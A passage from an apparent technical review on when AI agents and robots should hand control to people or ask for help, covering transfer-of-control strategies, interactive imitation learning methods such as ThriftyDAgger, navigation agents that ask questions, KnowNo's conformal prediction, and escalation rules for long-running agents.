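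Scerri and colleagues replaced these rules with *transfer-of-control strategies*, which are planned sequences of moves. In their notation, H(5)A means asking the human, waiting five minutes and then letting the agent decide. D is a change of plan that allows more time for the decision, so HDA means asking the human, postponing the meeting and then letting the agent decide. A strategy's expected value is the quality of the eventual decision minus penalties for waiting and for changing the plan.

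Suppose the user's decision would be worth 20 points more than the assistant's, and the user has a 10% chance of answering in any given minute. Waiting another minute then has an expected benefit of 2 points. If each minute of delay loses 1 point, the assistant should keep waiting, however long it has already waited. If the loss grows as more colleagues arrive, the assistant should take the decision back once the loss exceeds 2 points a minute. It should also do so if a long silence suggests that the user hasn't seen the message.

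Postponing is most useful when the user is moderately likely to reply. If the user is likely to answer soon, the assistant doesn't need the extra time, and if the user is very unlikely to answer, the extra time won't help.

The researchers estimated each strategy's value for different meetings. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding alone was worth 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely was worth −277, and asking before deciding was worth 41.9. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking before deciding was worth no more than deciding alone, because a reply took an hour on average.

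The final system planned each meeting as a Markov decision process with 2,800 states. Over seven months in 2000, it monitored nearly 700 meetings and made no mistakes as serious as the earlier ones. Users could also forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. The researchers then generated random teams of 3 to 25 decision-makers to check whether strategies for transferring control were useful outside this office. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once.

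### Robots that ask for help while they learn

A robot can learn a task by imitating recordings of a person, but a small mistake can put it in a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger mistakes. In *interactive imitation learning*, a person takes over in such situations during training, and the robot learns from the correction. A request for help can therefore prevent the current attempt from failing and make later requests less likely.

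If the person chooses when to step in, they have to watch the robot constantly. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot instead signals for the person to take over when the state is unfamiliar or when its estimated chance of completing the task is low. To detect unfamiliar states, the system trains several copies of the robot's policy on different samples of the data and measures how much their outputs differ. Threading a ring over a peg may be familiar but still delicate, so the second test can catch a problem that the first misses.

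The robot takes control back only when its next action would be close to the person's and its estimated risk of failure is below the median. This is stricter than the condition for asking, so control doesn't keep passing back and forth. The researchers measure the burden on the person as

number of switches × (time per switch + actions per intervention)

The experiments compared ThriftyDAgger with two earlier methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, which hand control to the person when the robot's action is likely to differ from the person's. LazyDAgger also waits longer before returning control to the robot. The table shows how often the simulated robot could thread the ring without help after training, and how much help it received per successful attempt during training.

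| Training method | Success without help | Interventions | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24% | 3.89 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 48% | 1.46 | 13.2 |
| Person chooses when to step in | 57% | 1.49 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73% | 0.88 | 43.6 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often but kept them busy for longer. By the burden formula, it was less work for the person than SafeDAgger only if each switch took longer than about 8 steps, and less work than letting the person choose only if each switch took longer than about 38. The extra demonstrations may explain part of its success. But a version without the familiarity test used 35.1 human actions per attempt and succeeded only 49% of the time, so the timing of requests seems to matter too.

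The researchers then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the people found 33.0 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, the averages were 5.1 tasks and 20.9 pairs. A test with a real surgical robot routing a cable was too small to show whether one method was better. The robot succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts after training with ThriftyDAgger, and in 10 of 15 after training in which the person chose when to step in.

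*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how to divide a few supervisors among many robots. Its best rule sends help first to stuck robots, then to uncertain ones, then to those likely to get stuck. Early in training, the rule leaves stuck robots idle, because steering another robot provides more useful training data than resetting one that will soon fail again. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, robots under this rule achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of supervision time as those under the alternatives.

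Those supervisors were programs that always responded to a given situation the same way. When two people supervised four real robot arms pushing blocks, the improvement was small. Hoque and colleagues suggest that people chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so the robots stayed uncertain in situations where they didn't need help.

A robot can also need help when its measured uncertainty is low. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example from simulated driving in which the car ahead suddenly turned. A person would have taken over, but the robot's uncertainty stayed low. The paper's method, AIM, trains a function to predict when a person would step in. It learns to give a score of −1 to actions that match the person's and +1 to actions that clearly differ. It also passes part of each score back to earlier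 steps, so the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake, as in the lane-closure example.

As the robot improves, AIM's scores fall and the robot asks for help less often. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in the burden of human takeovers and in learning efficiency. But AIM can still trigger a request for help when the robot's action differs harmlessly from the person's.

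### When mistakes come in clusters

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) applies switching to AI agents on long projects. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the result can then mislead it at the next step. In the paper's model, each mistake temporarily raises the rate of further mistakes, so the switching policy takes the agent's recent record into account. In logs from coding agents, a model that used past mistakes predicted later ones better than a model that didn't. This evidence is preliminary because the test sessions contained only 52 mistakes and the labels were provisional.

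The researchers then simulated a project in which an autonomous agent and a person working with AI assistance could hand control to each other, with a penalty for each switch. In an example run, the learned policy became more likely to bring in the person after mistakes and to return control to the agent after a quiet period. When the agent started in control, the policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the agent in control throughout (higher is better). When the person started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for leaving the person in control throughout.

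The best division of time depended heavily on the assumptions. When the agent started in control, the person's share of the time was 0.9% if past mistakes had half the standard effect on later ones, 46.4% at the standard level and 73.6% at one and a half times that level. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut the person's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. A higher switching fee lowered the person's share when the agent started in control and raised it when the person did.

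### Known states, steady people and easy handovers

These methods need a state that includes everything relevant, and enlarging it slows learning. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues' road has about 1,900 states. One more feature with five possible values would raise that above 9,000 and make the main term of the regret bound five times as large. Yan and colleagues also assume that the person overseeing the agent learns of each mistake at once. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using transfer-of-control strategies for modern agents, but notes that the models would have to allow for uncertainty about tool results, permissions, whether an action can be undone and whether a person is available.

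Another common assumption is that people behave the same way regardless of when they take over. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues' model doesn't include how long the driver has been in control. If it had learned the driver's accuracy only from people already at the wheel, it would hand over at the merge in the lane-closure example, with a predicted total cost of 13 and a true cost of 48. Straitouri and colleagues' second stage can correct for changes in behaviour, but only those that occur during training.

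Some changes in a person are easy to include in the state, but a driver's attention is harder to measure than, for example, the running count of cases used in the fatigue method of Zhang and colleagues. That method also worked for simulated experts whose fatigue patterns were not in its training data.

Handovers can also be harder than they are in these models. In Fleet-DAgger, supervisors move between robots instantly and understand each situation perfectly. ThriftyDAgger's burden formula includes the time a switch takes, but uses the same time for every switch, however much the person has to catch up on. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) points out that an operator might refuse to give control back in the middle of a manoeuvre, and proposes that the operator and the switching system negotiate the handover.

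## When navigating and instruction-following robots ask for help

When ThriftyDAgger's robot needed help, a person took over its controls. A robot can also keep control and ask a question. Researchers have studied this mainly with simulated robots that search homes for objects. The robot receives an instruction such as "find a mug" and has no map, only the view from its own camera. At each step it can move, turn, stop or ask for help.

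A robot that navigates or follows instructions can get stuck in three ways, each of which calls for a different kind of help. If it is lost, for example because it was told to find a mug but can't locate the kitchen, it needs directions. If it doesn't understand the instruction, it needs clarification, such as which bowl to put in the microwave when there are two. If it can't act, perhaps because its gripper can't hold the bowl, someone has to do the job for it.

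### Copying a teacher that marks when to ask

*Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduces a task called VNLA, set in 3D scans of residential buildings. The robot succeeds if it stops within two metres of the right object. It can ask for help from an advisor, a program that is always available and knows the shortest route. The advisor replies with the next four moves in simple language, such as "turn 60 degrees left, go forward 2 steps".

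The robot has a limited number of questions, set so that the advice covers 40% of the steps it is allowed:

questions = 0.4 × steps allowed / 4

With 20 steps, it can ask twice.

The robot learns when to ask by imitation. During training, a program called the teacher, which has the full map, marks the steps at which the robot should ask. The robot learns to predict these marks from its camera images, its remaining budget and its own doubts about where to go. The teacher marks a step if any of these is true:

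- the robot is more than 8 metres from the shortest path
- its probabilities for the next move are nearly even
- it has been in the same place for nine steps
- it has at least as many questions left as steps
- it has reached the goal but is about to walk on

The table shows how often the robot found the object.

| When the robot asks | Familiar buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.4% | 6.4% |
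| At the start, until its questions run out | 40.3% | 20.0% |
| At random | 43.0% | 25.1% |
| When its learned rule tells it to | 52.1% | 34.5% |
| When the teacher tells it to | 52.3% | 35.0% |

The learned rule did almost as well as the teacher, but the teacher's map added little. Nguyen and colleagues also trained robots with only some of the teacher's conditions. Robots succeeded in new buildings 35.5% of the time when trained with only the three conditions about even probabilities, standing still and leftover questions, and less than 9% of the time when trained with only the two that require knowing the route or the goal. A robot can check the first three conditions itself, so a fixed rule would probably have worked about as well as a learned one.

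Few buildings have an advisor who is always present and knows every route. In *Help, Anna!*, Nguyen and Daumé (2019) therefore scattered simulated helpers around the buildings in a task called HANNA. The robot can ask for help only within two metres of a helper, and each helper knows only certain routes. The helper replies with a picture of the place to stop and directions that a person once wrote for that route. Following the directions brings the robot closer to the object it is looking for, but not necessarily all the way. There is no fixed limit on the number of questions, but each search in the tests lasts at most 50 steps.

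A robot walking away from the kitchen may be lost, or it may be taking a detour that will get it to its target. The HANNA teacher therefore waits until the search is over. It then marks the steps after which the robot never got any closer, and the steps where the robot was unsure and its preferred move was wrong. It doesn't mark a place where the robot has already asked for help.

In new buildings, a robot that used a learned rule to decide when to ask for help succeeded in 45.4% of searches, up from 8.1% without help, and made an average of 4.4 requests per search. A robot that asked after every five steps made 7.1 requests and succeeded 33.6% of the time. In familiar buildings, both ways of asking raised success from 17% to about 87%, but the robot with the learned rule made fewer requests (2.7 instead of 3.5).

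Many of the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the answers, which better timing of requests alone can't fix. When Nguyen and Daumé made the robot follow every reply perfectly, success in new buildings rose to 79.0%. The robot also often failed to detect that it needed help. It recognised fewer than half of the steps at which it was lost, although it was right 77% of the time when it predicted that it was lost.

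### Putting a price on help

With reinforcement learning, a robot can learn from penalties when it needs help, whereas imitation requires someone to define this in advance. *Ask4Help* (Singh, Weihs and colleagues, 2022) leaves a finished navigation program unchanged and adds a small switching policy that can hand control to an expert. In training, the penalty was 10 for failing to find the object, 1 for the first request in a search and 0.01 for each step the expert took. The first request has a larger penalty than an expert step because interrupting someone is a bigger burden than keeping them for a few more steps.

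The expert took 17 steps per search on average. One request followed by 17 expert steps carries a total penalty of 1.17, so asking is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 12 percentage points. If the penalty for failure is 30, a gain of 4 points is enough. If the failure penalty is 1, asking is penalized more than failing, and the robot should never ask. Singh and colleagues trained a single policy on failure penalties from 1 to 30, so users can choose how often the robot asks for help without retraining it.

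In homes the robot had not seen in training, the expert's help raised success from 52% to 86%, with the expert in control for 13% of the steps. On a harder task, putting a room back as it was, help raised success from 7% to 90%, but the expert made 39% of the moves and would have succeeded 93% of the time alone.

In *Good Time to Ask*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) train a robot to search simulated kitchens for a target object. The robot can ask whether the object is in view, and a program answers by marking the object's position in the camera image. Every step reduces the robot's reward by 0.01, whether it moves or asks, so there is no extra penalty for asking. In familiar kitchens, about a third of the actions of a robot trained with this help always available were questions. By the researchers' measure, it should already have had a good estimate of the object's location for more than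 half of these questions.

It also became dependent on the answers. The table shows how often robots with different training found familiar kinds of object.

| Searches with a helper in training | Familiar kitchens, helper present | Familiar kitchens, helper absent | New kitchens, helper present | New kitchens, helper absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.2% | – | 18.6% |
| 25% | 51.6% | 40.6% | 35.7% | 23.1% |
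| 75% | 72.1% | 33.9% | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| All | 70.9% | 4.8% | 71.4% | 1.3% |

A robot that always had help during training almost never succeeded without it. Removing the helper from some training searches solved this problem, but the robot then gained less from help in new kitchens. When both the kitchen and the kind of object were new, robots trained with occasional help succeeded in fewer than 9% of searches even with the helper present, compared with 11.9% for a robot trained without help.

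### Choosing what to ask

The robots described so far can choose when to ask, but they always get the same kind of answer. Zhang and colleagues showed how much the answer's content matters by training a robot whose helper told it only whether the object was in view, not where it was. This robot succeeded in 23.7% of searches in new kitchens, compared with 71.4% for the robot whose helper marked the object's position and 63.2% for one whose helper described the position in a sentence.

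A robot that can choose what to ask can request the information its problem calls for. Singh and colleagues describe a system by Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé that learns to request different kinds of information, such as which objects are in view, what type of room it is in, or an intermediate goal. They object that a person may find some of this information hard to supply. Listing the objects in an image, for example, is easy for a program but would soon tire a person. *ELBA* (2023) describes an agent that learns both when and what to ask while it navigates and completes tasks, and reports that asking questions improved the agent's performance.

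### KnowNo: asking when more than one option remains

Robots that plan with a language model may know the building well and still misunderstand what the user wants. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, designed a system called KnowNo for this problem. It chooses each step as follows:

1. The language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
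2. The model then picks a letter. The probability it gives to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. The probability of a full sentence would be a poor measure, since it depends heavily on the sentence's length.
3. A method called *conformal prediction* removes the options whose confidence is below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

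The threshold comes from a *calibration set* of earlier scenarios in which someone has marked the correct option. The user picks a target success rate. The system ranks the confidences that the model gave to the correct options, from highest to lowest. With N scenarios, the threshold is the confidence at position

(N + 1) × target success rate, rounded up

Suppose there are nine scenarios, the target is 80%, and the model's confidences in the correct options are 95%, 91%, 88%, 80%, 74%, 66%, 52%, 30% and 12%. The position is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-highest confidence, 30%. The table applies this threshold to two new instructions and leaves out option E.

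| Option | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl in the microwave | 48% | 86% |
| Metal bowl in the microwave | 37% | 7% |
| Plastic bowl in the sink | 9% | 4% |
| Metal bowl in the sink | 6% | 3% |

For the vague instruction, two options reach 30%, so the robot asks which bowl the user means. For the clear instruction, only one option reaches 30%, so the robot goes ahead.

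The method works because, when the new scenario is ranked with the nine old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has an 80% chance of being in the top eight, in which case the correct option reaches the threshold. This requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every order of the ten scenarios is equally likely. Ren and colleagues assume that the scenarios are independent and come from the same source, which satisfies this condition.

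The model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate. When it isn't, more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, the robot asked for help in 67% of scenarios when it used Google's PaLM-2L. Ren and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E. The robot still met the target, but it asked for help in 86% of scenarios.

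The guarantee holds on average across scenarios, not for each type of scenario. If two thirds of instructions are clear and the rest are vague, a robot could meet an 80% target by being right about 95% of the clear ones and only 50% of the vague ones. A small calibration set can also be unrepresentative by chance. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and a stricter threshold, which made them 99% sure that their particular set would meet the target.

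With KnowNo, the user sets a success rate, and the robot asks for help as often as it must to reach that rate, even if the person is busy and a mistake would be harmless. The deferral rule, by contrast, takes into account the burden of a question and the seriousness of a mistake.

### Why several steps break the assumption

Each scene in a task depends on the robot's earlier actions. A robot that has put the wrong item away faces a scene unlike any in the calibration set, so exchangeability fails. Errors also accumulate, so a robot with an independent 80% chance of getting each of three steps right would complete only 51% of tasks correctly.

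Good calibration at each step does not determine how often the whole task succeeds, as Lin and colleagues show with a counterexample. Suppose a robot gets each step of a two-step task right 90% of the time. It completes 90% of tasks if its mistakes at both steps fall on the same tasks, but 80% if they always fall on different ones.

Ren and colleagues solve this by treating each whole task as one example. A task's score is the model's lowest confidence in the correct option at any step, so a task with confidences of 90%, 40% and 70% scores 40%. The system calculates one threshold from these scores and uses it at every step. The correct option then reaches the threshold at every step of a task with the target probability.

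This guarantee holds even if the robot makes mistakes. As long as the correct option remains at each step, either the robot carries it out or the person picks it. The robot therefore stays on the correct path, which is the only one the calibration set covers. If the correct option is ever missing, the whole task counts as a failure, and the target already allows for such failures.

The tasks must still come from the same source as the calibration set. A move to another home, longer tasks or a user with different tastes could break the guarantee, and the robot would then need new examples. Labelling 400 multi-step tasks took about four hours.

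The researchers tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food by a user's preferences over several steps, and on a mobile robot that did single-step tasks in an office kitchen. The targets were 75% for sorting and 85% for the kitchen tasks.

| Task and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
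| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The plans met their targets, but the robots asked a question in most trials. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a household robot might ask less often. A simpler method, which adds up the model's confidences until they reach a set total, needed more help to produce equally good plans. In the sorting task, it asked for help at 72% of steps, compared with 58% for KnowNo.

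In the kitchen, the robot's task completion rate was 11 percentage points lower than its rate of correct plans, because it sometimes had the right plan but couldn't carry it out. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot's actions succeed and that the description of the scene includes every relevant object. The system therefore doesn't ask for help when the robot is sure which bowl to pick up but is about to drop it.

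### When the expert is absent during training

KnowNo needs people to label scenarios in advance, and the reinforcement learning methods need an expert throughout training. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot or game character that gets neither kind of help in training. It masters its training tasks alone, then faces unfamiliar tasks with an expert available and must decide at each step whether to act or let the expert act. The paper's benchmark, YRC-Bench, includes grid puzzles, video games and a robot arm.

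For each step the expert takes, the benchmark subtracts a fraction of the expert's average reward per step. If the fraction is 1, leaving everything to the expert earns about zero. The benchmark averages the results over several fractions because users differ in how much they value the expert's time.

Without an expert, it is hard to know which rule for asking will work best. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the situation on the training tasks. They train a weaker copy of the agent on only a few of these tasks, use the original agent, which has mastered them all, as the expert, and choose the rule that works best for this pair. The simulation can be easier than the real test, because they accept a weaker copy that scores up to five times as high as the original agent does on the unfamiliar tasks.

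The researchers tested more than 2,600 rules from 23 methods in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell far short of a near-optimal rule that had trained on the test tasks with the expert present. The researchers attribute this gap mainly to the methods' reliance on a simple class of rules, rather than to the rehearsal, which suggests that choosing more carefully among existing methods would not be enough.

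More recent robots can use language models that process both images and text. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to such models. Agents should need less help as they improve, so the number of requests is a poor measure of how well an agent chooses when to ask. When Singh and colleagues replaced their navigation program with one that moved at random, the expert made 99% of the moves. In Li and colleagues' shared maze, the weakest language model gave the person 60% to 65% of moves. The researchers recommend measuring what an agent can do alone before judging how often it involves a person.

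### Helpers who are always prompt and correct

Most of these results come from helpers that are programs. VNLA's advisor, the HANNA helpers and the kitchen helper all reply accurately before the robot's next step. A simulated robot also loses little by standing still, unlike a Waymo car at a dark junction. The kitchen experiment did test searches with no helper, but the robot knew from the start of each search whether it had one, so it never had to decide how long to wait for a reply.

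KnowNo's guarantee likewise assumes that the person always picks the correct option if it is on the list. If the person picked a wrong one 5% of the time, the share of correct plans would fall by about 3 percentage points in the kitchen task, where the robot asked for help in 67% of trials. Ren and colleagues suggest including human error in the calibration.

Singh and colleagues tested their switching policy with experts worse than the one it had trained with. Over 131 searches, the robot succeeded 55.7% of the time without help and 87.7% with the original expert. When random moves replaced 40% of the expert's moves, the success rate was 80.2%. With 80% replaced, it was 61.8%, still higher than without help.

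The researchers also asked 11 people from their own institute to act as the expert, and the success rate was 81.6%. In many of the failures, the person misunderstood what counted as finding the object and ended the search with the object in sight but more than the permitted metre away. A random wrong turn adds a few steps and can be corrected by a later move, but the robot could not recover from these mistakes because the search was already over.

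## Which assumptions fail for long-running agents

The deferral rule assumes that each case is complete when it arrives and closed once someone has answered it. An agent that spends six hours preparing a loan offer takes hundreds of actions, many of which change what it or the officer can do next. The lender may not know whether the work was good until the offer is finished. Comparing expected costs still makes sense, but several assumptions that kept the comparison simple no longer hold.

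### Hundreds of decisions in place of one

An agent decides at every step whether to escalate, so small error rates add up. A rejector that needlessly defers 1% of 200 loan files wastes two reviews. But an agent that needlessly escalates at 1% of its steps will interrupt someone at least once in 87% of 200-step tasks, if the false alarms are independent. A missed escalation does less damage at first, because the agent can still ask at a later step if help would still be useful then.

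Deferral also assumes that the expert's answer settles the case. This is roughly true of a handoff, but after a question the agent keeps control and uses the answer in its later steps. The officer's chance of completing the task herself no longer matters. If b is the agent's chance of success now and b′ its expected chance once it has the answer, the question is worth asking when

(b′ − b) × error cost > cost of the question

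An officer who could never put the offer together herself may still greatly improve the agent's chance of success by saying whether seasonal income counts.

Brief help is less useful when the agent lacks the skill for the rest of the task. *TACIT-SWITCH* (Lei and Huang, 2026) tested this with two language models, using the larger one as the expert. On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the smaller model solved 17 alone and the larger one solved 68. When the larger model took over for single steps and then returned control, the pair solved 42. When it took over partway through and kept control, the pair solved 61 with about the same amount of computation. The two methods also used different rules to choose when to switch, so permanent control may not explain the whole difference.

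### Why late help may be worth less

In a long task, the expert's chance of being right depends on when the case arrives, which the deferral rule does not account for. Early on, the officer can still choose any loan terms, but fifty steps later the agent may have promised the applicant an interest rate and told the estate agent that the money is coming. Lin and colleagues note that deferral can achieve the most before the agent has committed to anything, and that its value may decline as side effects accumulate.

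A high risk of failure is therefore not enough reason to escalate. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with emailing the wrong person, which may not be. They recommend estimating the *intervention advantage*, the expected result if someone steps in now minus the expected result if the agent continues. In Chow's rule, the only alternative to answering is to abstain at a fixed penalty, so the advantage always rises with the risk and a threshold on risk is enough. With agents, a higher risk can come with a smaller advantage. An agent with a 50% risk of failure because of a vague request may only need to ask one question, while another with a 90% risk may already have sent the emails that will make it fail, leaving little for a person to fix.

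This advantage is hard to measure because most records show only the outcome of the whole task. For loan files, a lender can compare the model's answer with the officer's. The log of a failed 80-step task shows what the agent did alone, but not what would have happened if it had asked for help at step 12. Testing every possible handoff in a thousand 50-step tasks would take up to 50,000 extra runs. Another model could do those runs, but a person would remember the task after the first attempt.

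Lei and Huang avoid most of these runs by having each model attempt every training task once from the start. Where the smaller model failed and the larger one succeeded, a third model reads the failed attempt and marks a range of steps where a handoff looks useful. They train the switching rule on these ranges. In one test task, the smaller model had to put a clean ladle on a table, but kept putting it down and picking it up without washing it. The larger model took over after the ninth action and finished in six more.

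They also tested some of the marked steps by restarting the larger model from saved points in 34 failed attempts. It finished 21 tasks from the marked step, 23 from three steps earlier and 18 from three steps later. These differences are too small to establish that help becomes steadily less useful the later it comes, and all 34 were tasks the larger model had solved when it worked on them from the beginning. Choosing when to hand off each task still worked better than always handing off at the same step. On a larger set of 274 tasks, 159 were solved with the learned rule and 137 with a handoff after 16 actions, at a similar cost.

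A human expert also has to find out what has happened so far. A second model can read a long log in seconds, but the expert might need half an hour to understand what the agent tried, what it promised and which of its conclusions she can trust. If she skims the log to save time, she is more likely to make a mistake. Review time and the expert's accuracy therefore both depend on when the agent escalates.

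### A threshold for each step

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a version of the deferral rule that an agent can apply at every step. The "expert" in this paper is a stronger language model, which takes over permanently. The rule uses these quantities:

- B is the agent's estimated chance that its finished work will be correct
- q is the stronger model's chance of being correct
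- L is the cost of a wrong result
- γ (gamma) is the one-off cost of escalating
- κ (kappa) is the cost of each further step by the agent
- T is the total number of steps and t the number already taken, so T − t steps remain

Escalating now has an expected cost of γ + (1 − q) × L. Finishing alone costs (T − t) × κ + (1 − B) × L. The agent should escalate when the first amount is smaller, which means when

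B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

Without the last term, this is the deferral rule for a single case, with B, q, γ and L in place of m, h, R and E. The last term is the cost of the steps the agent avoids by stopping now.

Suppose q is 0.95, γ/L is 0.1 and κ/L is 0.005. With 20 steps left, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.95. With 10 steps left it is 0.90, and at the end it is 0.85. An agent whose estimate stays at 0.92 should therefore escalate with 20 steps left, but submit its own work if it has already reached the end.

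With a human expert, γ would grow as the history gets longer. Suppose a 40-step task has the same q, but κ/L is only 0.001, and γ starts at 5% of L and rises by 0.5% of L for every step the officer has to read about. The threshold then falls from 0.94 at the start to 0.70 at the end. Similarly, Shaikh says that when a model escalates to a stronger one, γ should include the cost of the text the stronger model has to reread. The rule also requires the number of steps left, which an agent working on an open-ended task usually doesn't have.

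### When to wait for more evidence

Shaikh's formula compares escalating now with never escalating. It leaves out a third option, which is to take one more step and then decide.

Suppose L is 100 and, as in the first example, escalating costs 10 and each step costs 0.5. Two steps remain, and the agent's estimated chance of success is 60%. This is below the threshold of 86%, so under the formula the agent should escalate, at an expected cost of 10 + 5 = 15. But the next step, comparing the payslips with the bank statements, is equally likely to raise the estimate to 95% or lower it to 25%. If the estimate rises, finishing alone has an expected cost of 0.5 + 5 = 5.5. If it falls, the agent can still escalate for 15. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 0.5 + (5.5 + 15)/2 = 10.75.

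The agent's average estimate after the check is still 60%, but waiting helps because the agent can choose differently depending on the result. The best rule accounts for this by working backwards from the end of the task, as in the lane-closure example. Shaikh proves that this rule still has a threshold at each step, provided that each new signal is independent of the earlier ones given whether the agent will succeed.

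Shaikh compared the rules in a simulation of 40-step tasks. The agent was right 60% of the time and the stronger model 90%. The last column is the total cost of computing, escalation and wrong answers, with each wrong answer counted as 100.

| Rule | Tasks escalated | Correct results | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0% | 60.1% | 47.9 |
| Always escalate | 100% | 90.1% | 24.9 |
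| Formula above | 68% | 93.4% | 19.5 |
| Best rule, allowing for waiting | 40% | 96.0% | 15.1 |

The formula escalated 62% of tasks at the first step, before the agent had gathered much evidence. The best rule's threshold stayed between 2% and 8% for almost the whole task, then rose to 75% at the end.

Waiting this long to escalate is unlikely to suit an agent that turns to a person. In the simulation, the stronger model had a 90% chance of success whether it took over at the first step or the last, escalation always cost the same, and waiting had no side effects. But if an agent's next step is to send the offer, it has to decide whether to ask before sending it. The constant success rate also explains how the pair could be more accurate than the stronger model alone.

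### How the estimate limits the rule

All of this depends on B, the estimated chance of success. Shaikh proves that, if the agent uses the formula, errors in the estimate raise the expected loss from a decision by at most L times their average size. An average error of 8 percentage points therefore adds at most 8% of the loss from a wrong result. The most harmful errors come from failing tasks that appear to be going well. When 30% of failing tasks in the simulation gave the same signals as successful ones, the agent escalated 37% of the time instead of 47%, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%.

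Shaikh also tested a simpler rule, with one fixed threshold, on 257 programming problems. Alone, a small model solved 62% of them and a larger model solved 81%. The small model handed 37% of the problems to the larger one, on average less than a third of the way through its answer. Together the models solved 75% and generated about as much text as the small model did alone.

Two results from this test make early escalation look harder than the formula suggests. In random pairs of one success and one failure, the estimate was higher for the success only 51% of the time at the start of an answer, and 76% at the end. An agent therefore has the least evidence at the start, when help could change the most. The formula also treats q as constant, but the larger model solved 96% of the problems that the small one solved and only 56% of those it failed. A single q of 81% therefore overstates how much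 an expert can help an agent that would otherwise fail.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The rules above add up average losses, which can hide the danger of a single irreparable error. An agent that avoids disaster with a probability of 99.9% at each step has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one. Trial and error is a poor way to learn such a task, because the first serious error may leave no chance to try again.

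*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in its current situation. A catastrophe here is any irreparable harm, including a vehicle crash or a serious medical error. The agent never observes how risky an action was, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. The goal is to avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor while asking less and less often.

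The first result is that, in the worst case, an agent must keep asking the mentor for help at a steady rate or it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, where knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. An agent that asks too rarely never gets advice about most groups and has to guess in them.

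The goal becomes achievable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. The proof also requires *local generalization*, which means that an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The agent mostly follows what it has learned from the mentor. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has already chosen the same action in a similar situation, and if not, it asks the mentor. Learning keeps the number of mistakes low, and the check limits how harmful each one can be. As the time horizon grows, the added chance of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks both approach zero.

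This agent asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar, while Shaikh's escalates when its estimated chance of success is low. The difference matters because an estimate learned from past tasks is probably least reliable in situations unlike any of them.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do useful work. In its example, an agent chooses between two actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The agent can't find out which is which by trying them, but it can ask a mentor. The algorithm's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps with a question again falls towards zero.

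That share may fall very slowly. The limit they prove on the number of questions grows in proportion to

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where T is the number of steps and n the number of features needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, a million steps would allow about 32,000 questions with one feature and about 534,000 with ten. The agent in the proof starts with no data at all, and Plaut and colleagues expect that existing data could reduce the number considerably. They also describe the algorithm as "not ready for practical usage", partly because it requires perfect detection of unfamiliar situations and full observation of everything relevant.

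The mentor in these proofs answers every question before the agent acts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists it may be better not to build the application. Because a capable mentor may be too expensive at scale, Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has no mentor but can abstain from acting when a situation looks unfamiliar. Abstaining works only where doing nothing is safe, and it wasn't safe for the Waymo cars that stopped at dark junctions.

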